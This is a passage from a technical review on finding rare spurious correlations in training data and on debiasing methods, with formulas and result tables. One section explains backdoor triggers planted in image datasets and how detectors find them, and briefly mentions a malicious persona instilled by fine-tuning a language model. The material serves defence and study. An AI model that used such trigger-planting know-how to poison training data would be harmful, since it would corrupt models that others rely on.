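Even a perfect list of the people with glasses would not show that glasses are irrelevant to gender. Suppose 500 of the men also have beards and none of the women do. Beards and glasses then have the same relationship to the label in the training data, and we need knowledge of the world to tell that beards will remain the better predictor of gender.

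*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for data pooled from several environments, such as different places or time periods. The core feature predicts the label equally well in every environment, while the cue's relationship to the label changes. The theorem states that another process, with part of the cue among its core features, could have generated exactly the same pooled data. A method that receives only inputs and labels therefore can't identify which process is the real one.

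Their example uses images of digits with two features, shape and colour. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label in two equally large environments.

| | Shape agrees with the label | Colour agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape is the core feature | 75% in both | 80% in one, 90% in the other |
| Colour is the core feature | 80% in one, 70% in the other | 85% in both |

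After pooling, shape agrees with the label in 75% of images and colour in 85%, whether the core feature is shape or colour. Each combination of shape, colour and label also has the same frequency in both cases. For example, both features agree with the label in 0.75 × 0.85, or about 64%, of the images. Environment labels make the core feature easy to identify, because only its agreement with the label stays the same across environments.

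Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested four methods on images where the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time. A model that used only the core feature would score about 75% in the first column and 85% in the second.

| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
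| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Environment inference uses a first model's behaviour to divide the data into environments, then looks for features that predict the label equally well in all of them. It did well when the spurious cue was easier to learn than the core feature, and very badly when the core feature was easier. Its success in the first case therefore depended on the assumption that the easier feature is the cue, which the data could not confirm.

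Lin and colleagues also show why dividing the data into environments by inputs and labels can go wrong. Suppose one environment contains all the images whose shape agrees with the label, and another contains the rest. Shape then always agrees with the label in the first environment and never in the second, so it looks unstable even if it is the core feature.

Real data show a similar ambiguity. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured how much information different features carry about the label. In a film dataset, some features of appearance and setting carried more information about genre than several features relevant to the task, so the amount of information a feature carries about the label is a poor guide to its relevance.

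This theorem concerns deciding whether a feature is relevant, which is just as much of a problem for strong cues as for weak ones. Colour, for example, is a common and fairly reliable cue, and anyone can sort the digits by it, but sorting them doesn't show whether colour is relevant. A cue's weakness mainly affects the search for samples that share it, so the theorem doesn't explain why weak cues are hard to detect.

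### A rare cue looks like any other rare feature

Research on backdoor attacks comes closer to the search problem. In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants a cue, called a trigger, in a small part of the training data so that the model later gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions. They pasted hats onto some of the cat images in ImageNet, a large photo collection, without changing any labels. Adding a hat to other images then made the trained model more likely to answer "cat". Natural features in the unaltered dataset can have the same effect. For example, a tennis ball can make a model answer "tennis ball" for an image of something else.

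These examples make the argument plausible but don't prove it. They also show that "find the trigger" is an unclear instruction. The images with hats are not hard to find, since someone who asked for all the cats in hats could get them.

Khaddaj and colleagues then propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average margin on samples with feature $\phi$ when the training set contains $k$ other samples with that feature. The feature's strength is the gain from adding one more:

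$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

The assumption is that the trigger is stronger, by some minimum amount, than every other feature found in the same number of samples. Strength here means the effect of each additional sample that contains the feature. That effect can be large even when few samples contain the feature, so a rare cue can meet this condition.

To measure it, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much the presence of each training sample changed the output for every other sample. They then searched for a group of samples that strongly supported one another. If the trigger is the strongest feature and the estimates are accurate enough, the best group is exactly the set of samples with the trigger. An exact search would take too long, so they used an approximate one.

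This detector uses only training behaviour and combines information across samples. In two of its eight tests, the trigger resembled a weak spurious cue because it was on correctly labelled images that had not been adversarially altered. In these two tests, the detector's scores separated images with the trigger well from those without it, with AUCs of 0.91 and 0.96. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of the training set raised accuracy on test images with the trigger from 72% to 84% in one test and from 52% to 85% in the other.

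These results count against the claim that no detector based on training behaviour can succeed. They don't settle the eyeglasses case, because the triggers were artificial and the assumption may fail for glasses. Most men with glasses are well supported by the 4,500 men without them, so removing the other carriers would barely change their margins. The hard carriers depend more on one another. If the method worked on glasses, it might find the harmful carriers first, unlike a detector that looks for large margins. Testing this would be straightforward but would take a lot of computation.

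The assumption can also fail for a cue that is too common. In one test with triggers in 5% of the training images, models trained on half the data learned the trigger so well that further examples made no difference. The AUC for the estimated strengths was 0.61, but it rose to 0.99 when each model saw only 30% of the data.

A strong feature may also be legitimate. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, for which one more example rapidly improves accuracy. A detector that removed the examples with the strongest feature could remove these dogs, so a person still has to check what it flags.

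### How far apart the carriers must be

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, describe a method that needs much less computation but works only under a certain condition. They take a trained network's internal features for all the samples of one class and find the direction in which these features vary most. If the trigger causes most of this variation, the samples with the trigger lie at one end.

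Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the class that contains the trigger, and let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the mean features of clean samples and samples with the trigger. Suppose that neither group's variance exceeds $\sigma^2$ in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the groups are separable if

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The clean samples and the carriers are "separable" if there is a distance $t$ from the overall mean, measured along the direction of greatest variation, such that less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean samples lies beyond $t$ and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the carriers lies within it. With 500 carriers in a class of 5,000, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so almost 450 of the 4,500 clean samples could lie beyond $t$, about as many as the carriers there.

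The required gap grows as the cue becomes rarer because of how the cue contributes to the overall variance. Along the line between the two means, a difference between them adds

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2$$

If the cue appears in few samples or moves them only slightly, it adds little, and some other difference between the samples determines the direction.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it doesn't prove that detection will fail. For comparison, the third column of the table gives the gap that would be enough for detection if the features followed a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ and someone already knew the right direction. The last column gives the variance that this smaller gap would add.

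| Share of the class with the cue | Gap that guarantees separation | Gap needed if the direction is known | Variance added by the smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (glasses) | 7.7σ | 3.4σ | 1.0σ² |
| 5% | 11σ | 3.8σ | 0.7σ² |
| 2% (line in 100 CIFAR-10 images) | 17σ | 4.5σ | 0.4σ² |
| 0.17% ("never" in 100 contradictions) | 59σ | 6.1σ | 0.06σ² |

If the direction is known, rarity raises the required gap only from 3.4σ to 6.1σ. The spectral method must also find the direction, which is the larger problem. In the last row, a cue that moved its carriers by 6σ would add only 6% to the variance, so any feature that varied somewhat more than the rest could hide it. A common cue with a tiny effect is hard to find for the same reason. If glasses moved the features by 0.2σ, as in the earlier example with margins, and 10% of the men wore them, the glasses would add 0.4% to the variance.

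Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with as few as 250 trigger images, or 5% of a class. In many of the tests it removed every image with a trigger. But these images were mislabelled, such as planes labelled as birds, so the network had to rely on the trigger to fit them. Men with glasses are correctly labelled as men, so the network is much less likely to separate them from other men.

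Detection can also fail for reasons other than rarity. When Khaddaj and colleagues tested the spectral method in their eight settings, accuracy on images with the trigger stayed at 31% or below in three. One of these had triggers in 1.5% of the training data, but the other two had them in 5%.

A more recent theorem has a similar limit. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for the cue in a model's weights, not in its samples. Their cue is a trait shared by all the examples used to fine-tune a language model, such as a malicious persona in code with hidden security flaws. They show that the main direction of the weight change matches the trait's direction at least as closely as

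$$1 - \frac{2\lVert\mu_T\rVert}{\bar\alpha_S\sqrt{r_T}}$$

apart from a term that shrinks with more data. Here $\bar\alpha_S$ is the size of the trait's average gradient, $\lVert\mu_T\rVert$ the size of the task's, and $r_T$ the number of separate skills in the task. A perfect match would be 1. With 16 skills, the bound is 0.95 if the trait's gradient is ten times the task's, 0.5 if they are equal, and 0 if the trait's is half as large.

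The theorem assumes that the trait's gradient is much larger than the task's and that every example has the trait. If only a tenth of the examples had the trait, its average gradient would fall to a tenth, and the bound of 0.95 would fall to about 0.5 even if the theorem still applied. So the method can work without labels, but only for a cue that dominates fine-tuning.

### When someone already suspects the cue

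Outside information makes the search much easier, especially once someone has named a possible cue. If we suspect glasses, we can run a pretrained glasses detector over the training set. Suppose it detects glasses on 98% of the faces that have them and wrongly detects them on 1% of the faces that don't. The table shows what it would find among 5,000 men.

| Men with glasses | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
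|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 490 | 45 | 92% |
| 100 | 98 | 49 | 67% |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 16% |

Rarity still lowers the precision, but a person now has to check only 60 to 535 photographs instead of 5,000. The detector can be this accurate because it was trained elsewhere to recognise glasses, so it no longer matters that glasses have little effect on the gender classifier's training.

A vision-language model, which places images and descriptions in a shared space, could do the same without a dedicated detector. Given a description of the cue in words, it would rank the images by their similarity to that description. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) suggests this as a way to reduce human work. The method should work better for glasses than for a cue that is hard to put into words, such as the noise pattern of a particular camera.

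People can also annotate a random sample of the training data. If 1% of the samples conflict with the cue, 1,000 annotations will find about 10, though anything from 4 to 17 would be unsurprising. Ten samples are too few to measure accuracy well, since the standard error is about 14 percentage points if the true accuracy is 70%.

In the eyeglasses data, annotating 1,000 samples would yield about 50 men with glasses and no conflicting samples. That is enough to reveal the correlation, since 50 glasses wearers would be unlikely to all be men by chance. It may also be enough to train a simple glasses detector on top of a pretrained network. For a cue in only 0.2% of the dataset, a 95% chance of finding at least one sample that carries it would require about 1,500 annotations.

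Annotators also have to know what to record. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that many correction methods need group labels for at least a representative subset of the data. A random sample of the eyeglasses data is representative of the training set, but it can't supply the missing examples of women wearing glasses.

Another approach is to insert the suspected cue into test inputs and measure how the predictions change. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious score for this purpose. Take inputs that lack cue $c$ and that the model does not assign to the cue's class $j$. The score is the share that it assigns to $j$ after someone inserts the cue:

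$$\text{SC}_{c,j} = P\big(f(x+c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \ne j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted class and $x+c$ is the input with the cue added. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* uses a score of the same name that is more sensitive, because it counts any large enough rise in the probability of the cue's class, even when the prediction stays the same.

Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious if its score is above 0.85, and normal if its score is below 0.1 for every cue they test. A weak cue's score can easily fall between these limits, as the weaker line's did on a similar measure in Mulchandani and Kim's CIFAR-10 experiment.

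Insertion tests are especially useful for rare cues because the tester can add the cue to as many inputs as needed, so a cue in 0.2% of the training data is as easy to test as one in 95%. The test shows whether the model relies on the cue, but not which training samples caused that reliance. It also needs a control, because drawn-on glasses might change a prediction just by covering the eyes. Adding the same glasses to inputs for a model that never trained on them would help separate this effect from reliance on the cue.

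### When nobody has thought of the cue

Some information can help without identifying the cue. In *ZIN*, Lin and colleagues propose using side information, such as the time or place of a photograph, to divide the data into environments. This works under two main conditions: the side information must not further help predict the label once the core feature is known, and it must allow a division into environments where the cue's relationship to the label differs.

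In a test on CelebA, the task was to predict smiling and the spurious cue was gender. The method received up to seven other attributes, such as age and glasses, but not gender. With all seven, worst-case test accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 47.6% for ordinary training and 75.0% for invariant risk minimisation with gender labels. With only one attribute, accuracy was 47.6%, the same as for ordinary training.

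This approach gains little information when the cue is rare. Suppose half of the eyeglasses data comes from a source where no man wears glasses and half from one where 20% of the men do. Among people without glasses, women make up 50% in the first source and 56% in the second. If we already know whether a person wears glasses, learning the source reduces the uncertainty about gender by only about 0.002 bits, compared with 0.014 bits for colour in the digit example. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows more generally that recovering the core features is statistically impossible when the environments differ too little.

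Wang and colleagues instead ask people to recognise cues that a network has already learned. For each class in ImageNet, they took the five internal features of a network that contributed most to the class's score. People then viewed the images that activated each feature most strongly, with heatmaps of the relevant regions, and judged whether the feature belonged to the class. They marked 630 of the 5,000 pairs of classes and features as spurious, across 357 classes. The judgement depended on the class, so a feature that responds to flowers is core for daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies.

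The images can then be ranked by how strongly they activate the spurious features. A lighter version of the method, which trains only a new final layer, revealed that glasses were a cue for one class in a race classification task, even though nobody had designed the dataset to contain a cue.

Selecting features by their average contribution over the whole class works poorly for rare cues. If glasses add 5.4 to the score of each man who wears them, as in the earlier two-feature model, they add an average of 0.54 when 10% of the men wear them and 0.11 when 2% do. Five other features could easily have higher averages and be selected instead. Selecting features by their largest contributions to individual images might work better, but people would also have to check more harmless oddities.

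Explanation methods aim to show what a model has used, so they might also reveal a cue. Adebayo and colleagues tested them on models trained to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The methods included heatmaps, scores for concepts chosen by the user, and rankings of the training samples that most influenced a prediction.

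When the user knew about the tag and examined images with it, the heatmaps usually highlighted it. But they also tended to highlight the tag for models that did not rely on it. The methods had trouble with the blurred background even when the user knew to look for it.

To simulate an unknown cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations from spurious and normal models on images without the cue. They conclude that the methods could not reliably reveal the problem. The heatmap results for the tag models support this less clearly. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the spurious and normal models' heatmaps was 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on their scale, so the heatmaps did differ. But a user normally has only one model and nothing to compare it with.

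They also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a model before. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told about possible cues | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training samples | 3 | 3 | 3 |
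| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Heatmaps and concept scores made people somewhat more cautious about the spurious model, but only the group that had concept scores and had been told about the possible cues clearly rejected it.

All of these models relied heavily on their cues. When a cue is rare, there is the further problem that most explanations are for images without it. Someone who looks at 20 random training images has a 64% chance of seeing at least one image with the cue if 5% of the data contains it, but only a 4% chance if 0.2% does.

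Inspecting the model can occasionally avoid this problem. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* describes a simple network trained on handwritten digits, some of which had a small pattern in the top left corner. The weights from that corner were small when no training images had the pattern, and they grew as more images had it. The change stood out in a plot because digits rarely reach that corner. Glasses would not stand out this way because they are in the same part of the image as the core feature.

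A mistake after training may be the most practical clue to a spurious signal. If the classifier labels a woman with glasses as a man because of the glasses, her photograph contains the cue even if nobody has thought of it. Adebayo and colleagues ranked training samples by their influence on a test input with the cue. The top-ranked samples included more with the cue when the model relied on it. A ranking for the misclassified woman could therefore bring up men with glasses, and a person might then notice what they have in common.

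## What goes wrong when detection-based debiasing is applied anyway?

People who train a classifier rarely know whether their data contain a strong spurious cue, a weak one or none. Debiasing as a precaution is risky because the standard methods reweight samples even when there is no bias. Just Train Twice upweights every sample its first model gets wrong, and Learning from Failure weights every sample by its losses, whatever caused them. When the cue is weak, these weights mostly reflect how hard a sample is, and the result can be much worse than ordinary training.

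### Hard samples and wrong labels

The eyeglasses data contain no bias-conflicting samples, so the samples that a first model misclassifies can only be hard or mislabelled. Some will be men with glasses whose faces are hard to classify, and these do the most harm of all the samples that carry the spurious signal.

In the earlier example of 500 men with glasses, the 50 who are hard to classify contribute 35 to the gradient on the cue's weight. The model misclassifies them, so they enter the error set. If the second round of training counts each of them 20 times, their contribution rises to 700. No woman wears glasses, so no upweighted sample contributes in the opposite direction. The method could therefore strengthen the correlation it is meant to remove. This is a prediction of the simple two-feature model, not an experimental result. The other upweighted samples might also offset part of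 the effect by improving the core feature.

Upweighting hard samples can also help. Liu and colleagues upweighted the samples that their first model got wrong. When they replaced the bias-aligned samples in this set with random samples from the same groups, worst-group accuracy fell significantly, so the misclassified aligned samples were evidently worth the extra weight.

Wrong labels are more clearly harmful. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (Ahn and Yun, 2022) added them to benchmarks with a strong cue and tested three methods: Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure, and DisEnt, a related method that also mixes features from different samples. As the share of wrong labels rose, all three became worse than ordinary training.

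These methods compare the first model's prediction with the recorded label, so they can't distinguish a wrong label from a misleading cue. The table gives an illustrative example. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is and does not depend on the label.

| Sample | Recorded label | Probability of "waterbird" | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | Waterbird | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.33 |
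| Waterbird on water | Landbird (wrong) | 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.06 |

The mislabelled bird has twice the loss of the conflicting one, so a method based on loss would emphasise it more. Ranking by entropy reverses the order. Ahn and Yun's entropy scores separated conflicting from aligned samples whether or not their labels were correct.

Ahn and Yun tried removing the wrong labels before debiasing, but this did not work. On a dataset with almost 5,000 wrong labels, several cleaning methods removed nearly all of them but also discarded valuable conflicting samples, which, like mislabelled samples, are hard to fit. Ahn and Yun therefore debias by entropy first and deal with the wrong labels afterwards. On coloured digits with 1% conflicting samples and 10% wrong labels, this raised accuracy on unbiased test data from 39.24% to 91.81%.

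The entropy score still relies on a first model whose predictions are confident for aligned samples and uncertain for conflicting ones. If the cue is weak, the model's predictions will be uncertain for any unclear photograph, and entropy will measure difficulty again. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) found in a similar test on coloured digits that the damage from wrong labels also varies between methods.

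### Why samples without the cue lose weight

The auxiliary model is supposed to learn only the cue. Kuang and colleagues argue that this works on benchmarks partly because most samples there are aligned. When most samples are bias-neutral, the auxiliary model learns mainly from samples that let it learn only the core feature, and it fits them with low loss.

Learning from Failure gives a sample a low weight in the debiased model's training when the auxiliary model has a low loss on it. If the auxiliary model gives the true label of a clear, neutral photograph a probability of 0.99 and the debiased model gives it 0.9, the photograph's weight is about 0.09. For an unclear photograph with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.4, the weight is about 0.77. If 95% of the photographs are clear and 5% are unclear, the unclear ones receive almost a third of the total weight.

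Kuang and colleagues tracked the sample weights on a dataset with one strongly biased colour and found that Learning from Failure gave neutral samples too little weight. The debiased model therefore learns less from these samples, although nothing in them competes with the core feature. Accuracy on neutral test samples was 90.3% for ordinary training and 63.7% for Learning from Failure.

The consequences could be worse for methods that discard data. Fazla and Hashemi keep as little as 10% of the training set, and when they keep that little, they select the samples with high cue scores first. If those scores measured core difficulty instead, the method would discard the clearest examples.

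### Three kinds of bias and no bias

Kuang and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, with background colour as the cue for the digit, and on Corrupted CIFAR-10, with image distortion as the cue for the object. They built versions with different bias magnitude (how informative a cue is) and bias prevalence (how many samples contain an informative one):

- In the high-magnitude, high-prevalence version, all ten colours are cues, and 98% of the images with a given colour show its digit. This is the usual benchmark pattern.
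- The high-magnitude, low-prevalence version has only one such colour.
- In the low-magnitude, low-prevalence version, all ten colours are cues again, but only 50% of the images with a given colour show its digit.
- In the unbiased version, the figure is 10% for every colour, as expected by chance.

Besides ordinary training (ERM), they tested Learning from Failure, DisEnt, and a version of each with BiasEnsemble. BiasEnsemble first trains several biased models and uses them to filter out conflicting samples, so that the auxiliary model relies more exclusively on the cue. The tables give percentages averaged over three runs. In cells with two numbers, the first is accuracy on conflicting samples and the second is average accuracy on a balanced test set. The unbiased column gives only average accuracy.

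| Colored MNIST | Unbiased | Low magnitude, low prevalence | High magnitude, low prevalence | High magnitude, high prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.1 | 91.1 / 91.7 | 85.2 / 89.8 | 48.5 / 53.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 70.2 | 68.4 / 69.7 | 58.0 / 63.3 | 65.6 / 64.6 |
| DisEnt | 75.2 | 73.9 / 74.9 | 66.5 / 72.2 | 68.3 / 67.4 |
| BiasEnsemble, Learning from Failure | 84.1 | 83.6 / 83.5 | 80.0 / 82.3 | 66.9 / 67.6 |
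| BiasEnsemble, DisEnt | 80.7 | 81.1 / 81.0 | 77.6 / 80.2 | 67.5 / 68.5 |

| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Unbiased | Low magnitude, low prevalence | High magnitude, low prevalence | High magnitude, high prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.9 | 62.5 / 64.3 | 55.9 / 65.1 | 29.4 / 35.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 52.0 | 55.0 / 55.4 | 47.7 / 54.1 | 35.3 / 39.0 |
| DisEnt | 58.5 | 55.5 / 56.1 | 52.5 / 54.5 | 36.0 / 39.5 |
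| BiasEnsemble, Learning from Failure | 55.6 | 52.1 / 54.0 | 51.0 / 54.0 | 31.5 / 36.6 |
| BiasEnsemble, DisEnt | 58.6 | 56.6 / 57.2 | 49.1 / 56.3 | 34.2 / 38.6 |

On the benchmark pattern, every method beat ERM on conflicting samples, but in both low-prevalence versions, every method did worse than ERM, even on the conflicting samples it was supposed to help.

On Colored MNIST, the average accuracy of Learning from Failure stays between 63% and 70% in all four settings, while ERM ranges from 53% to 94%. The method looks good on the benchmark mainly because ERM does so badly there. The harm is clearest in the unbiased setting, where the images contain no spurious cue to remove and average accuracy falls from 94.14% with ERM to 70.19% with Learning from Failure.

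Kuang and colleagues also varied magnitude and prevalence gradually on Colored MNIST. As magnitude rose, the accuracy of Learning from Failure increased, then fell once the bias became extreme. As they raised prevalence by turning more colours into cues, its accuracy generally kept rising, which fits the argument that the method depends on high prevalence.

Neither low-prevalence version closely matches the eyeglasses data. If the ten colours are equally common, the single biased colour appears in about 98% of the images of its digit, whereas only 10% of the men wear glasses. In the low-magnitude version, each colour has a magnitude of about 0.37, so the prevalence would be 1 at the threshold of 0.1 that Kuang and colleagues used for COCO and COMPAS. They classify all of this version's samples as aligned or conflicting, so neglect of neutral samples can't explain the drop there. A broader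 explanation that covers all the versions is that the auxiliary model learned the core feature, and the debiased model then neglected the samples that showed it clearly.

### Why the cue survives the upweighting

A poor flagged set also limits how much upweighting can reduce the correlation. Suppose that 90 of 100 samples are aligned and 10 conflicting, and that the first model misclassifies 18 of the aligned samples and 6 of the conflicting ones. If the second round counts each error $m$ times, the aligned share of the total weight is

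$$\lambda' = \frac{72 + 18m}{76 + 24m}$$

The aligned share falls from 90% to 83% at $m = 5$ and to 78% at $m = 20$. It cannot fall below 75%, the aligned share of the error set. With a perfect flagged set, $m = 9$ would bring it to 50% and remove the correlation.

The remaining correlation gives the model a reason to keep the cue even after it has learned the core feature. Qiu and colleagues describe this with two numbers, the core feature's contribution to the score $\gamma_c$ and the cue's contribution $\gamma_s$. If $\phi$ is the logistic function and the cue agrees with the label for a share $\lambda$ of the samples, the loss (up to a constant factor) is

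$$L = -\lambda \ln \phi(\gamma_c + \gamma_s) - (1-\lambda)\ln \phi(\gamma_c - \gamma_s)$$

Before the model has learned anything about the core feature, the best value of $\gamma_s$ is $\ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$, or 2.2 at $\lambda = 0.9$. As $\gamma_c$ grows without limit, the value that minimises Qiu and colleagues' loss falls to half of that, or 1.1, and not to zero as they write. With the aligned share at its floor of 75%, the limit is still 0.55. A contribution of this size can decide the prediction on test images that show the core feature poorly.

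Their experiments also showed that the network's internal features still encoded a strongly correlated cue after long training, even with regularisation. When the cue agreed with the label only about 60% of the time, it faded from the features as the network learned the core feature.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether imperfect detection was still good enough by upsampling the samples the detectors had flagged on their two harder datasets, the staircase functions and the paired photographs of animals and vehicles. They used the best detection result from any stopping time, a choice that requires knowing the true groups. Worst-group accuracy still did not improve. It was 42% on the staircase data and 53% on the photographs, where guessing between two classes would give 50%.

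Better detection can make the same upweighting more effective. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), which introduced SPARE, reports that Just Train Twice places many minority samples in the majority and so wrongly downweights them. Applying Just Train Twice's upsampling to SPARE's groups improved on the original method by 4.5%. Grouping was the weak step in that comparison, but Qiu and colleagues found that SPARE's grouping also failed on the harder datasets.

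In the eyeglasses data, even perfect upweighting of the flagged samples would not help. Everyone with glasses is a man, so aligned samples make up 100% of the people with glasses under any weights. Reweighting can weaken the cue only by giving the men with glasses less weight.

### Destroying the core feature

If the auxiliary model fails because it learns the core feature, one remedy is to hide that feature from it. Kuang and colleagues call this Debias in Destruction. The auxiliary model $M_b$ trains on altered inputs with the original labels,

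$$\text{Loss}_b = \ell\big(M_b(T(x)),\, y\big)$$

where $T$ is a transformation that destroys the core feature. The debiased model still trains on intact inputs. For most image datasets, $T$ cuts the image into patches and shuffles them, which breaks up shapes but preserves colours. For text, it shuffles the words of a sentence, which destroys much of the meaning but leaves a cue such as "never" in place. For a CelebA task with hair colour as the class, it turns the photographs grey.

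The gains were largest where the original methods had done the most damage. On Colored MNIST, destruction raised Learning from Failure's accuracy on conflicting samples by 22.6 points in the low-magnitude version and 32.6 points in the version with one strong colour, but only 1.3 points on the benchmark pattern. With unbiased data, average accuracy rose from 70.19% to 93.18%.

These gains look smaller when compared with ERM, because the repair mostly recovers accuracy that was lost to the debiasing. Four methods, two datasets and two low-prevalence versions of each give 16 comparisons on conflicting samples. The repaired methods beat ERM in four of them, all on Colored MNIST with one strong colour, where the repaired Learning from Failure reached 90.5% and ERM 85.2%. ERM stayed ahead in the other 12, and it beat every method on unbiased data. On unbiased Corrupted CIFAR-10, for example, the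 repaired Learning from Failure scored 57.3% and ERM 67.9%.

The choice of transformation matters too. Kuang and colleagues tried several on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with one strong distortion. Without a transformation, Learning from Failure averaged 54.2% accuracy. Shuffling patches 8 pixels wide raised this to 63.1%, but patches of 2, 4 and 16 pixels gave between 53.7% and 55.4%. Kuang and colleagues suggest the gains were smaller than for digits because objects also have textures and colours that survive shuffling.

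In another test, a block covered the centre of each image, and the largest block gave 55.8%. If its listed size of 32 is a width in pixels, it hid the entire 32-pixel image, including the distortion. An auxiliary model can't capture a cue from a blank image, so part of the gain in these experiments may not come from capturing the cue.

In principle, the method could work for eyeglasses if the photographs contained no other sign of gender. The best auxiliary model would then be almost certain that a person with glasses is a man, and would give men without glasses a probability of about 0.47 of being male. If the debiased model gave both groups of men a probability of 0.9, the method would downweight the men with glasses to about 0.09, compared with about 0.88 for the men without them.

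But this requires knowing which parts of a face to destroy, and the cue has to survive. Shuffling patches might break up the glasses along with the face. Kuang and colleagues describe their method as needing no information about the cue. That is true of the formula, but in practice one can't tell whether a transformation spares the cue without some idea of what the cue is.

### What validation accuracy hides

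A drop from 94% to 70% would be obvious on ordinary validation data. It is harder to tell whether a drop in average accuracy comes with better worst-group accuracy. Kuang and colleagues' results on three real datasets show how misleading the average can be. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. Group DRO uses group labels.

| Method | MultiNLI | CivilComments | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
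| ERM | 80.1 / 76.4 | 92.1 / 50.9 | 95.8 / 45.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 80.5 / 73.0 | 91.3 / 59.5 | 80.5 / 73.1 |
| Just Train Twice with destruction | 81.6 / 75.7 | 91.6 / 65.9 | 86.9 / 81.6 |
| Group DRO | 82.1 / 78.7 | 83.9 / 80.2 | 92.0 / 91.5 |

On MultiNLI, Just Train Twice slightly raised average accuracy but lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.4 points. On CelebA, it lowered average accuracy by 15 points but raised worst-group accuracy by 28. Choosing by average accuracy alone would mean keeping the method on MultiNLI and rejecting it on CelebA, and both choices would be wrong if the goal is to improve worst-group accuracy.

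A balanced test set can hide the opposite problem, overcorrection. On Colored MNIST with one strong colour, ERM correctly classified 99.3% of the aligned test images. DisEnt with BiasEnsemble correctly classified 41.8%, and adding destruction lowered this to 32.0%. Aligned images are 1% of the balanced test set, so the drop hardly affected average accuracy. They would make up about 10% of data like the training set.

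Most methods also need group labels to choose their settings, such as when to stop training the first model, how many samples to flag and how much weight to add. Qiu and colleagues point out that published results usually come from settings tuned on a validation set that would not be available in practice. Tuning Just Train Twice by average accuracy instead lowered its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 24 points.

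Le and colleagues report competitive worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks without group labels, even for validation, so some methods can work without these labels when the cue is strong. Users would still need labelled test data to find out whether a method had worked on their own problem. Explanation tools don't replace that data, since Adebayo and colleagues found them useful only when the user already knew which visible cue to check.

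Labelling the validation data would not be enough for the eyeglasses classifier either, because a validation set collected the same way as the training set would contain no women with glasses.

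## Can the correlation be removed without finding its carriers?

Most of the harm comes from carriers whose core features are hard to learn. Mulchandani and Kim use this fact to avoid having to detect carriers. They discard the hardest samples in the training set, whether or not these contain a cue, which removes some of the harmful carriers.

### Pruning the hardest samples

The procedure has four steps:

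1. Train a network on the full dataset for a short time, which is 10 of 25 epochs for the eyeglasses data and one of 50 for Hard ImageNet.
2. Compute each sample's difficulty score at that point.
3. Discard the same share of samples from every class, starting with the hardest.
4. Train a new network on the rest.

Removing the same share of samples from every class avoids cutting mainly from a class that is difficult overall. None of the steps uses group labels or knowledge of the cue.

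Suppose again that 500 of 5,000 men wear glasses and that these 500 are evenly spread from easy to hard. Discarding the hardest 10% of the class removes 500 men, only about 50 of whom wear glasses. But in the earlier example, 50 hard carriers contributed 89% of the group's push on the cue's weight. Someone who knew who wore glasses could remove only those 50 photographs. Without that knowledge, discarding the hardest 10% of both classes removes 1,000 photographs, 20 times as many.

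The even spread is an approximation, because a cue makes the samples that carry it at least slightly easier to fit. The table uses the earlier model of normally distributed scores and shows how many carriers the same cut would remove if the cue shifted their scores towards the easy end.

| Shift due to the cue, in standard deviations | Carriers removed | Carriers left among the 50 with the hardest core features |
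|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 36 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 |
| 1 | 6 | 44 |
| 3 | 0 | 50 |

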